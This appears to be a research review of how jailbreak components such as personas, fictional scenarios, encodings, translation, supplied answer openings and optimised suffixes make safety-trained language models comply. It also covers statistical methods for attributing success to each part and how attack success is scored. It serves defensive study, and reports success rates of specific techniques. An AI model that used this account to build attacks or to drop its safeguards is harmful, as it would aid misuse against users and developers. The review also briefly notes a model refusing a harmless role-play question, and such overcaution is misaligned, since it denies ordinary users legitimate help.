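# Which parts of a jailbreak cause safety training to fail: ablations, factorial experiments and interpretability

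## Jailbreaks, their parts, and why safety training fails

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks combine several devices. One prompt may give the model a character to play, set the request inside a story, translate it into another language and specify the format of the answer. Researchers try to find out which parts cause the model to comply, whether some parts work only with others, and what each part changes in the computations that would normally lead to a refusal.

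Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by their target. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training, while a prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user with an attacker's, as when someone makes a translation tool write code. The two overlap, so evidence about prompt injections is relevant to jailbreaks, but only loosely.

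Defences have improved, but unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, but also a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, meaning that one reusable attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. All four models faced the same building blocks, so how well a part works also depends on the model.

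### How a model reads a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on everything before it, including whatever the model has already written. (This matters a good deal for jailbreaks that control the first words of the answer.)

Most current models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a vector, a long list of numbers. A layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both modules add their output to the vector:

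new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The vectors that run through the layers in this way, one per token, make up the residual stream. Later layers read what earlier layers wrote there, so researchers look in it for signals such as the refusal direction, a pattern discussed in later sections. Chat systems wrap each message in a template, whose last tokens mark where the user's message ends and the answer begins. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) measures the model's state at those tokens because they are the last ones the model processes before it starts its answer.

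### Safety training and refusal

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining gives the model its languages and knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI does the second part. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, other models score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI traditionally taught models at this stage to either comply in full or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues call this approach brittle. They asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical question about igniting pyrotechnics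 in two wordings, and it answered the neutral one in full but refused the one that sounded more mischievous.

For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completions, a training method that assesses the safety of the answer rather than the intent of the user. The reward is a safety score between 0 and 1 multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. When OpenAI compared otherwise similar models, those trained with safe-completions gave safer answers to ambiguous requests than those trained to refuse, and did about as well on openly malicious ones. A model trained this way may give a harmless partial answer where an older one would have refused, so the absence of a refusal no longer shows that an attack worked.

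Commercial systems add safeguards around the model, such as input and output filters. When a jailbreak fails against a company's chatbot, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped it.

### The parts of a jailbreak

A persona gives the model a role to play, such as an expert, a villain or an AI without restrictions. A scenario places the request in a story, a game or a supposed research project. Both can leave the request itself undisguised. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) group the two as one of seven families of techniques. In the 1,364 adversarial conversations they collected from students, role play was the most common component of combined attacks.

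Other components, which this report calls transforms, rewrite the request itself. An encoding puts the request into a cipher or a scheme such as Base64, a standard way of writing binary data as text. A translation puts it into another language, often one that is rare in the model's training data. Both preserve the request's meaning, provided the model can recover it.

Output instructions constrain the reply without changing the request. They may fix the reply's format or length, forbid common refusal phrases, or require the reply to begin with particular agreeable words. This last kind differs from a supplied answer opening, where the attacker writes the first words directly into the model's side of the conversation. The model can decline to follow an instruction, but a supplied opening is already in place and the model continues from it. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A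 few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that this Chinese open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with as many as 99.4% when they supplied the opening.

Demonstrations are invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The model picks up the pattern from its context and continues it. An optimised suffix is a string, often gibberish to humans, that a search algorithm finds by testing many candidates for their effect on the model's output.

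Many cases are borderline, and Damianakis and Psounis sensibly classify a stretch of text by what it changes: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the situation, or the form of the response. For example, assigning the model a role changes the situation, while a user's claim to be the boss gives a reason for complying. When they labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, the median template used two of these six classes and three narrower techniques. Those templates were prompt injections, but Giarrusso and colleagues also gave most of their jailbreak conversations more than one label.

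A harmless case shows how a prompt divides. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained small language models never to produce the word "purple". Suppose someone wants such a model to name the colour that red and blue paint make, and wraps the question as follows. (The wrapping is only an illustration; Kim and colleagues used optimised suffixes.)

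| Part | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Request | Asks which colour red and blue paint make |
| Persona | Has the model answer as an art teacher |
| Scenario | Sets the exchange in a story about a paint shop |
| Translation | Puts the question into French |
| Output instruction | Demands one English word and no explanation |
| Answer opening | Supplies the first words of the teacher's reply |

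Even here, the parts depend somewhat on each other. The demand for an English word makes sense mainly because the question is in French, and the opening makes sense only if there is a teacher. An experimenter who deletes one part may have to decide what to do about another.

### Two proposed failure modes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the most influential account of why jailbreaks work, proposes two ways that safety training fails.

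Wei and colleagues call the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a prompt may tell the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. The model complies because the instruction looks innocent and training penalises refusing innocent instructions. In the text the model learned from, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model is more likely to continue than to refuse. Banning the usual wording of refusals works in a similar way. The ban makes the first tokens of a refusal less probable, and once the model has started another answer, coherence favours finishing it. Wei and colleagues extend the explanation to elaborate role-play prompts, which combine dense instructions about a character with a demand that the answer start in that character's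 name.

They trace the conflict to the training objective. The reinforcement-learning objective they discuss rewards good answers, but it also penalises the model for moving far from its pretrained version and includes a term for predicting ordinary text. So even safety training involves some trade-off between safety and continuing text plausibly.

Their other failure mode, mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that no safety example covers. A model that learned to read Base64 from the web but was trained to refuse only plain-language requests may decode a harmful request and answer it. Wei and colleagues explain jailbreaks that use encodings, ciphers, word substitutions and translation in this way. These jailbreaks require a model capable enough to understand the altered request. GPT-3.5 Turbo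 mostly could not follow Base64 requests, while GPT-4 could, and it applied fewer safeguards to them than to plain text.

The remaining components are harder to classify as either competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Kim and colleagues treat a failure on prompts far from the training examples as mismatched generalization, which would cover optimised suffixes. But the search for such a suffix commonly aims to produce an affirmative opening, which is a mechanism of competing objectives. Demonstrations also look like competing objectives if pretraining teaches the model to continue patterns, though a very long run of them is an unusual input and so may also involve mismatched generalization. Output instructions fall into both categories even in the original account, where Wei and colleagues put a ban on long words under competing objectives and a request for an uncommon data format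 under mismatched generalization.

This flexibility is a weakness because almost any successful prompt either contains an instruction or looks unusual, so an analyst can nearly always name a failure mode after the fact. Wei and colleagues could not see the training data or internals of the commercial models they tested, and they acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect, but they also supported their account with ablations, which a later section describes. Despite these limits, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the same distinction.

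Some later evidence fits both explanations. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) concerns prompts that break off and invite the model to complete harmful text. Safety tuning on three kinds of incomplete prompt made models more vulnerable to most of the other kinds, which is a failure to generalise. The paper also attributes the vulnerability to a conflict between two objectives, refusing abruptly and continuing the text coherently.

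Wei and colleagues also concluded that larger models and more data would not cure either problem by themselves. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) supports this. It found that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097), and credited the improvements to engineering investment. Wei and colleagues made the stronger suggestion that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training. That is harder to judge now, because two of the four models FAR.AI tested have withstood every attack in its toolkit, but those models also have layers of defence beyond training.

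### The attribution problem

In the paint shop example, the model avoids the forbidden word when asked the plain question, but produces it when all five parts surround the question. Five parts, each present or absent, make 2⁵ = 32 possible prompts, and the experimenter has seen only two of them. The supplied opening may have caused the whole change while the other four parts had no effect, or the persona and the scenario may work only as a pair. It is also possible that any one of three parts would have been enough, in which case deleting one part at a time would change nothing and might wrongly suggest that none of them matters. A high success rate for the full bundle can't distinguish between these explanations, however many requests the experimenter tries.

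In one case, researchers credited a jailbreak's success to its obscure language when its prompt-writing strategies were responsible. Earlier work had reported that requests in classical Chinese, combined with an automated search over such strategies, got past models' safeguards. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) tested the language and the strategies separately, adding Shanghainese and Cantonese and using 50 harmful requests on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Translation alone succeeded on 0 to 8% of requests. Adding the strategies raised the rate to 98 to 100%, and the rate was just as high when the prompts were in standard Mandarin. A generic set of strategies with no cultural content reached 100% in plain English.

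The ceiling success rate may be overstated, since a second automated judge put it at 88.8%, but the contrast with translation alone is far too large for that to matter. A more serious limit is that the "strategy bank" combines roles, scenarios, pretexts and formats. Xu showed that the dialect was not the main cause but did not determine which of the strategies was.

This difference matters to defenders because a filter that flags Cantonese would burden people who speak Cantonese, and the same attack would still work in Mandarin. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 shows a related mistake in training. Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in their test failed. The model even refused a harmless question in a role-play wrapper. But for each request in their main test set, at least one of their other attacks succeeded. The training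 had dealt with one component and made the model somewhat less useful to ordinary users, but it hadn't fixed the weakness that the other attacks exploited.

Kim and colleagues saw the same thing with a less disputable measure of failure, whether an answer contains the word "purple". Their best fine-tuning kept the word out of every answer to ordinary test questions, but optimised suffixes cut the defence's success rate to 3.5% at most. Training on a set of those suffixes restored the rate to 100% against new suffixes made the same way. The models had apparently learned to resist particular strings, because optimising suffixes again, this time against the retrained models, cut the rate to between 0 and 8.7%.

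A defender can sometimes protect a model without knowing which parts of a jailbreak cause safety training to fail. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a wrapped request as it would to the bare one, whatever the wrapper contains. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that one version strongly defended Gemini 2.5 Flash. But training uses a particular set of wrappers, and protection against a new wrapper presumably depends on whether it works through the same parts as those used in training.

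## Defining how much one part contributes

How much a persona raises a jailbreak's success rate can depend on what else the prompt contains, so any estimate of its contribution depends on which comparison is used. Statisticians and game theorists have several standard comparisons, which can give very different estimates from the same data.

Write v(S) for the success rate when a prompt contains the set S of components and no others. Then v(none) is the rate for the bare request and v(all) is the rate for the full jailbreak. (What should count as a success is a separate problem, and the next section deals with it.)

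Take an invented example. An experimenter splits a jailbreak into a persona (P), an encoding (E) and an output instruction (O), tries all eight combinations on the same harmful requests, and gets these rates:

| Parts present | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| P | 5% |
| E | 4% |
| O | 10% |
| P and E | 8% |
| P and O | 40% |
| E and O | 12% |
| P, E and O | 45% |

Together the three parts add 43 percentage points.

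### Adding one part or taking one away

The two cheapest measures need only one comparison per part:

solo effect of i = v(i) − v(none)

leave-one-out effect of i = v(all) − v(all but i)

For the persona, the solo effect is 5 − 2 = 3 points and the leave-one-out effect is 45 − 12 = 33 points. The same two effects are 2 and 5 points for the encoding, and 8 and 37 points for the output instruction. An experimenter who tested each part alone would therefore think the persona nearly worthless, while one who removed parts from the full jailbreak would think it nearly indispensable. Both results are correct, because the persona adds little to a bare request but a great deal to a prompt that already has the output instruction.

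The solo effects sum to 13 points and the leave-one-out effects sum to 75, so neither set adds up to 43 points. The leave-one-out sum is higher because deleting either the persona or the output instruction removes most of their joint effect, and the method attributes the whole loss to each.

Redundant parts show the opposite pattern, with solo effects larger than leave-one-out effects. If two parts each raise the rate from 0 to 40% alone, and the pair also gives 40%, each has a solo effect of 40 percentage points and a leave-one-out effect of zero.

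### Averaging over contexts

The factorial main effect averages over every combination of the other parts:

main effect of i = average of v(S + i) − v(S), over all sets S that leave out i

Here S + i means the set S with i added. The persona adds 3 points to the bare request, 4 to the request with the encoding, 30 to the request with the output instruction and 33 to the request with both. Its main effect is the average of these, 17.5 points. The encoding's main effect is 3 points and the output instruction's is 22.

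Weighting the contexts equally is only a convention. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) lets the researcher choose weights to suit the question. If nine in ten real versions of this jailbreak included the output instruction, and half of them included the encoding, the persona's average effect in those versions would be about 28.7 points.

Such experiments are usually analysed with regression, where the persona's coefficient depends on how the analyst codes the parts. If each part is coded 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the model includes all the interactions, the coefficient is the persona's solo effect, 3 points. If the codes are +1 and −1, doubling the coefficient gives 17.5 points. Papers can report either number as "the main effect", so it's worth checking the coding before comparing two studies.

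### Interactions

The pairwise interaction measures how far two parts together depart from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction of i and j = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none)

Without the encoding, the persona and the output instruction have an interaction of 40 − 5 − 10 + 2 = 27 points. The last term adds back the baseline, because subtracting both single rates removes it once too often. The interaction is also the difference between the 30 points the persona adds with the output instruction and the 3 points it adds without it. The persona and the encoding have an interaction of 1 point, and the encoding and the output instruction have none.

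When the encoding is present, the interaction of persona and output instruction is 45 − 8 − 12 + 4 = 29 points. This is 2 points more than without the encoding, and that difference is the three-way interaction. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) defines the term differently. It combines output formats, personas and urgent wording in harmless coding prompts, and calculates the three-way interaction as the score of the full combination minus the baseline and all three solo effects. In the invented example this would be 45 − (2 + 3 + 2 + 8) = 30 points, nearly all of it due to the pairing of persona and output instruction. A reader who assumed the first definition might look for a mechanism that needs all three parts.

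The word "synergy" is also ambiguous. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies simple jailbreak transformations in pairs and counts a pair as synergistic if it is more effective than either transformation alone. The encoding and the output instruction would count as synergistic, because they reach 12% together but 4% and 10% separately, even though their interaction is exactly zero.

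An experimenter can get a hint of interactions without running every combination. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, studied the small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. They proved that a suitably weighted average of all the pairwise interactions depends only on the gaps between leave-one-out and solo effects:

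average interaction = average of (leave-one-out effect − solo effect) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of parts. In the example the gaps are 30, 3 and 29 points, so the average interaction is about 10.3 points per pair. For a jailbreak with five parts this takes 12 prompts instead of 32. It can't show which pair is responsible, though, and positive and negative interactions may cancel.

Interactions also need more data than main effects. If each of the eight prompts ran on its own random sample of 100 requests, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 2.3 points for the persona's main effect and 6.3 for the 27-point interaction. An interaction of 5 points would be indistinguishable from chance error. In medicine, too, factorial trials are often too small to detect interactions, as Walter and Belo (2023) note in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*.

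### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide what a group wins among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a jailbreak, the players are the components and the winnings are the rise in the success rate. The formula is

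φ(i) = sum, over all sets S that leave out i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of parts in S and the exclamation mark means a factorial, as in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.

The weights are easier to understand by imagining the parts being added one at a time, in every possible order. Three parts have six orders. The persona comes first in two of them and adds 3 points each time. It comes second in two more, adding 4 points after the encoding and 30 after the output instruction. In the last two it comes third and adds 33 points each time. Its average contribution is (3 + 3 + 4 + 30 + 33 + 33) / 6, or about 17.7 points. The orders are used only in this calculation and don't change the text of the finished prompt.

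| Measure, in points | P | E | O | Sum before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 33 | 5 | 37 | 75 |
| Main effect | 17.5 | 3 | 22 | 42.5 |
| Shapley value | 17.7 | 3.2 | 22.2 | 43 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 43 points. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) lists this property among the axioms that single out the Shapley formula. The axioms also require that parts that contribute equally in every context get equal credit, and that when two games are added together, each part's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

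In game theory, the main effect is called the Banzhaf value, which gives every set S the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets*, 2020). The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ in how they divide interactions. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the parts involved, so the persona gets its own 3 points, half of the 27, half of the 1 and a third of the 2. Under the Banzhaf value, each member of a three-way interaction gets only a quarter of it, which follows from a result in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026). The remaining quarter of the 2 points is not assigned to any part, so the main effects sum to 42.5. The difference is small here, but *Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering* (2023) gives a database example in which the two values rank the same two items in opposite orders.

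Splitting interactions equally is a fairness rule, and the result is of little use to a defender dealing with a particular prompt. The persona adds 3 or 4 points without the output instruction and 30 or more with it, never close to the 17.7 points that an equal split assigns it. A defender who wants to know how much less effective the full jailbreak would be if a filter removed the persona needs the leave-one-out effect.

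A Shapley value is an average, so it can hide whether a part raises the score in some combinations and lowers it in others. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five harmless prompt components, such as planning, tool use and reflection, on question answering. An instruction to reason in a set structure had a positive Shapley value, but it lowered the score when added to tool use alone. When planning and reflection were also present, it raised the score by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. This reversal may well be noise, because the prompt with all four components scored 0.254 in that run but averaged only 0.170 over ten runs.

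The formula also assumes that any set of parts can occur together, which isn't always true. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) ran 8,192 versions of a prompt for a simple sum, with seven alternative instructions that could only appear one at a time. They changed the formula's weights so that each component's value is averaged over only the prompts it could join. There is less agreement on the right formula for interactions, because the usual axioms don't single one out (*Faith-Shap*, 2022).

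### The scale problem

Everything so far subtracts one percentage from another. One can also compare rates by dividing them, or by dividing their odds, where the odds of a rate p are p / (1 − p). Walter and Belo define the interaction on each scale, with 1 meaning no interaction on the last two:

ratio of rates: v(ij) × v(none) / [ v(i) × v(j) ]

ratio of odds: the same formula, with the odds in place of each rate

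In another invented example, a bare request succeeds 2% of the time, one part raises this to 10%, another raises it to 20%, and both together raise it to 60%. In percentage points, the interaction is 60 − 10 − 20 + 2 = 32, which looks like strong synergy. The corresponding odds are about 0.020, 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5, which gives an interaction odds ratio of about 1.1. There is almost no interaction on this scale, because the joint rate would be 58% if each part multiplied the odds by the same factor as it does alone. If we compare success rates as ratios instead, one part multiplies the rate by 5 and the other by 10, but the pair multiplies it by 30 rather than 50. The interaction ratio is then 30/50 = 0.6, and the parts seem to interfere with each other.

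The two scales suit different questions. Points show a defender how many more requests in a hundred get through, and *Distributional interaction*, an epidemiology paper, cites a persuasive argument for using them to judge synergy. Odds suit a model in which each part shifts a hidden tendency to comply by a fixed amount, and the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. The same shift then changes the rate very little near zero and much more near the middle. Two parts could act independently in such a model and still produce the 32 points.

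*Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, argues that ratios of rates fit causes that act in successive stages. A jailbreak might work this way, with one part affecting whether the model recognises harm and another affecting what it does next. But how well a scale fits is weak evidence for a mechanism. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, warns that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism, and the same caution seems right for language models.

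If two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on at least one scale, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. An interaction is therefore more convincing when it appears on every scale. In the first example, the interaction between the persona and the output instruction is 27 points as a difference, 1.6 as a ratio of rates and about 2.3 as an odds ratio. A part that helps in one context and harms in another also does so on every scale. The easiest remedy is to publish the rate for every combination, so that readers can calculate the interaction on any scale.

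When a rate is already near its maximum, no choice of scale can show how much another part contributes. Jadhav and colleagues left OpenAI's o3-mini out of their interaction analysis because single constraints had already raised its score by 20 to 30 points, leaving too little room for further increases. Xu's dialect experiment had the same problem. The prompt-writing strategies almost always worked in plain Mandarin, so even a dialect with a real effect could hardly have raised their success rate.

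### What makes the comparison causal

The difference between two success rates measures a part's effect only if nothing else differs. Statisticians often describe this using potential outcomes. Each unit, here a harmful request, has an outcome under every combination of parts, including combinations nobody tries. A patient in a trial can usually receive only one combination, so researchers assign patients at random and compare averages. An experimenter testing prompts can instead run each request under every combination, in a fresh conversation each time, so that every success rate covers the same mix of easy and hard requests. Jadhav and colleagues did this with 164 coding problems and 27 conditions. They compared pairs of conditions with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems whose result differed between the two.

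Jailbreaks collected from the internet offer no such guarantee. Prompts with personas may also be longer or come from more skilled writers, so researchers could mistake the effect of length or skill for the effect of the persona.

Averages can hide interactions even in a clean experiment. Suppose that for half of the requests either part alone is enough, while for the other half both are needed. The success rate is 0% with neither part, 50% with each part alone and 100% with both, so the average interaction is zero, although the parts interact on every request. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define factorial effects for each unit before averaging them, which at least lets researchers ask how much the effects vary between units.

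*On finite-population Bayesian inferences for 2ᴷ factorial designs with binary outcomes* (2018) explicitly states the framework's two assumptions, that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome and that each treatment has only one version. Using fresh conversations satisfies the first. The second is a problem for prompts because there are countless ways to write a persona. When Liu reworded the components in three ways, tool use alone beat the full set every time, but the rankings of six combinations agreed poorly between wordings (rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.49). A study with one persona measures the effect of that particular text, so researchers need to test several personas to learn much about personas in general.

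"Absent" also needs a definition. Herren and colleagues show that Shapley values depend on the baseline that stands in for a missing feature. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) measures the contributions of four modules of an AI agent by swapping each one for a default version instead of removing it. A villain persona could be compared with no persona or with a bland one. Comparing it with a bland one separates the effect of villainy from the effect of playing a role.

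Each comparison should also change only one thing, which can be difficult. Liu's tool-use component included the instructions for submitting an answer, so prompts without it scored close to zero partly because the model had no proper way to answer. Liu acknowledges that the component's large Shapley value reflects both the effect of tool use and the effect of being able to submit an answer.

Length is a common confound because every added part makes the prompt longer. Jadhav and colleagues tracked length but could not separate its effect from that of their constraints. Liu replaced real components with meaningless padding of equal length, and scores fell from 0.18–0.20 to about 0.03, so length was not the source of the benefit. Length might still explain why further components made tool use worse, but testing that would require comparing tool use with and without padding. Lauziere and colleagues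 included a lone underscore among their instructions as a smaller control for the effect of adding any token at all.

The order of the parts can also matter. In a preliminary test, Liu found that results for the same two components differed by 62% between their best and worst orders. An experimenter can either fix the order and report results for that order, or vary it and average the results.

One transform can also erase another. For example, putting a capitalised sentence in lower case undoes the capitalisation. An experimenter who missed this would record the prompt as containing both transforms when it contained only one, and would then report an interaction that was really a preparation error. Bugnot and colleagues therefore check each chained prompt for what they call completeness, meaning that both changes are still present in the final prompt.

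### Shapley values for whole attacks

A recent method called A-MESS uses the same formula to measure how much attacks help a defender. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat whole attacks as the players, and v(S) is the safety of a model after a defender has trained it on the attacks in S or placed examples of them in its context. The attacks are sources of defensive data and are not combined into one prompt. A high Shapley value for role play therefore means that examples of role play help the defender, whereas a high value for the persona in the invented example means that the persona helps the jailbreak succeed.

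An attack's success rate can be a poor guide to its usefulness for defence. Zhou and colleagues ranked ten kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B by success rate and by the safety gained from defending with each one alone, and the two rankings were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.215). Role play never succeeded but ranked second for usefulness, while optimised suffixes succeeded most often, at 62%, but ranked seventh. Their usefulness scores were close, though, at 0.890 and 0.846, and these scores measure each attack by itself rather than its Shapley value. With ten attacks and one model, the low correlation is suggestive at most.

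The results on choosing several attacks at once again show that solo effects are a poor guide. On another model, Ministral-3-8B, the four attacks with the largest solo effects gave a safety score of 0.545, about the same as four attacks chosen at random. Adding attacks one at a time, each time picking the one that helped most given those already chosen, gave 0.940. Taking the four attacks with the highest success rates gave 0.861, so in that setting attack success was a much better guide than the rankings on Llama would suggest.

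## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

All the measures in the previous section are based on a success rate, so they depend on what the experimenter counts as a success. Researchers use at least four outcomes, each usually harder to reach than the one before.

| Outcome | What the scorer looks for | What can pass by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | No refusal phrase in the answer | Gibberish, evasion or a change of subject |
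| Unsafe text | Harmful or offensive content of any kind | Abuse that doesn't help with the request |
| An answer to the request | Specific, relevant content | Convincing invention |
| An accurate and useful answer | Correct content, as good as the model can give | Very little, but the scorer must know the right answer |

Harmful compliance, meaning an answer that supplies the requested harmful content, starts at the third outcome. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by counting a single forbidden word, but responses to most harmful requests are harder to score.

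The definition of success matters for attribution because a component can stop a model from refusing and also spoil its answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers in three ways. Translation into rare languages was the best attack, at 96.0%, under a keyword check that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It was the worst, at 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

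The third scorer, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, put translation at 62.7%. It would be natural to think of it as a judge of medium strictness, but it gave a fictional-scenario attack 0% where the language model gave 37.3%. Changing the scorer can therefore reorder the attacks as well as lower all their scores. (Nguyen and colleagues did not check their language-model judge against human labels, so the 2.7% may be somewhat off.)

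### StrongREJECT

That judge followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues built after a failed replication and described in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the start of an answer that looked like bomb instructions. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

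StrongREJECT has a language model rate each answer as follows:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the formula rescales the other two ratings from 1–5 to 0–1. An answer that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest value for both ratings has a final score of zero, the same as a refusal.

Five human labellers rated 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak. Compared with their ratings, matching refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the StrongREJECT grader overstated it by 0.012. Rankings matter more for working out which parts of a jailbreak cause the failure. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, StrongREJECT ranked the jailbreaks much as people did (rank correlation 0.846), while phrase matching tended to rank them in the opposite order (−0.394).

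Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks damage a model's abilities, and tested this in two experiments where the model's willingness to answer wasn't a factor. In one, they used 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. In the other, they added the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers. But some of this correlation may come from measuring refusals by phrase matching. A jailbreak that makes a model produce gibberish scores high on willingness, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases, and low on ability.

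### What jailbreaks cost in capability

StrongREJECT rewards a convincing answer even if it is wrong. To measure accuracy, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school sums to be about things like bombs, which set off the model's own safety training. They then jailbroke the models and calculated

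jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

where jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model did not refuse. If a model normally gets 80% right and a jailbroken one gets 60%, the tax is 25%.

On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, long runs of demonstrations reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%. Two rewriting attacks got past Claude's refusals on more than 99% of questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. They also found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

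Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about capability in an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless biology questions from five benchmarks. The averages below come from their published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Average share lost |
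|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

About two thirds of the last model's remaining loss came from one benchmark of long DNA-cloning problems, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, its accuracy fell by about 5 points at most.

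The type of attack also affected how much accuracy the models lost. Role play and injected instructions lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably but mostly lowered the stronger models' accuracy by less than 10%, and an optimised suffix had almost no effect on any model. The loss from ciphers shrank more gradually as models got stronger. The stronger models could read simple ciphers such as Base64 with little loss, while a few elaborate ones lowered every model's accuracy. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues audited, accuracy correlated strongly with whether the model had decoded the question (0.793).

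This may explain the disagreement about capability. More capable models are better at decoding, which most jailbreaks in the Anthropic study required and most in the earlier study did not. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

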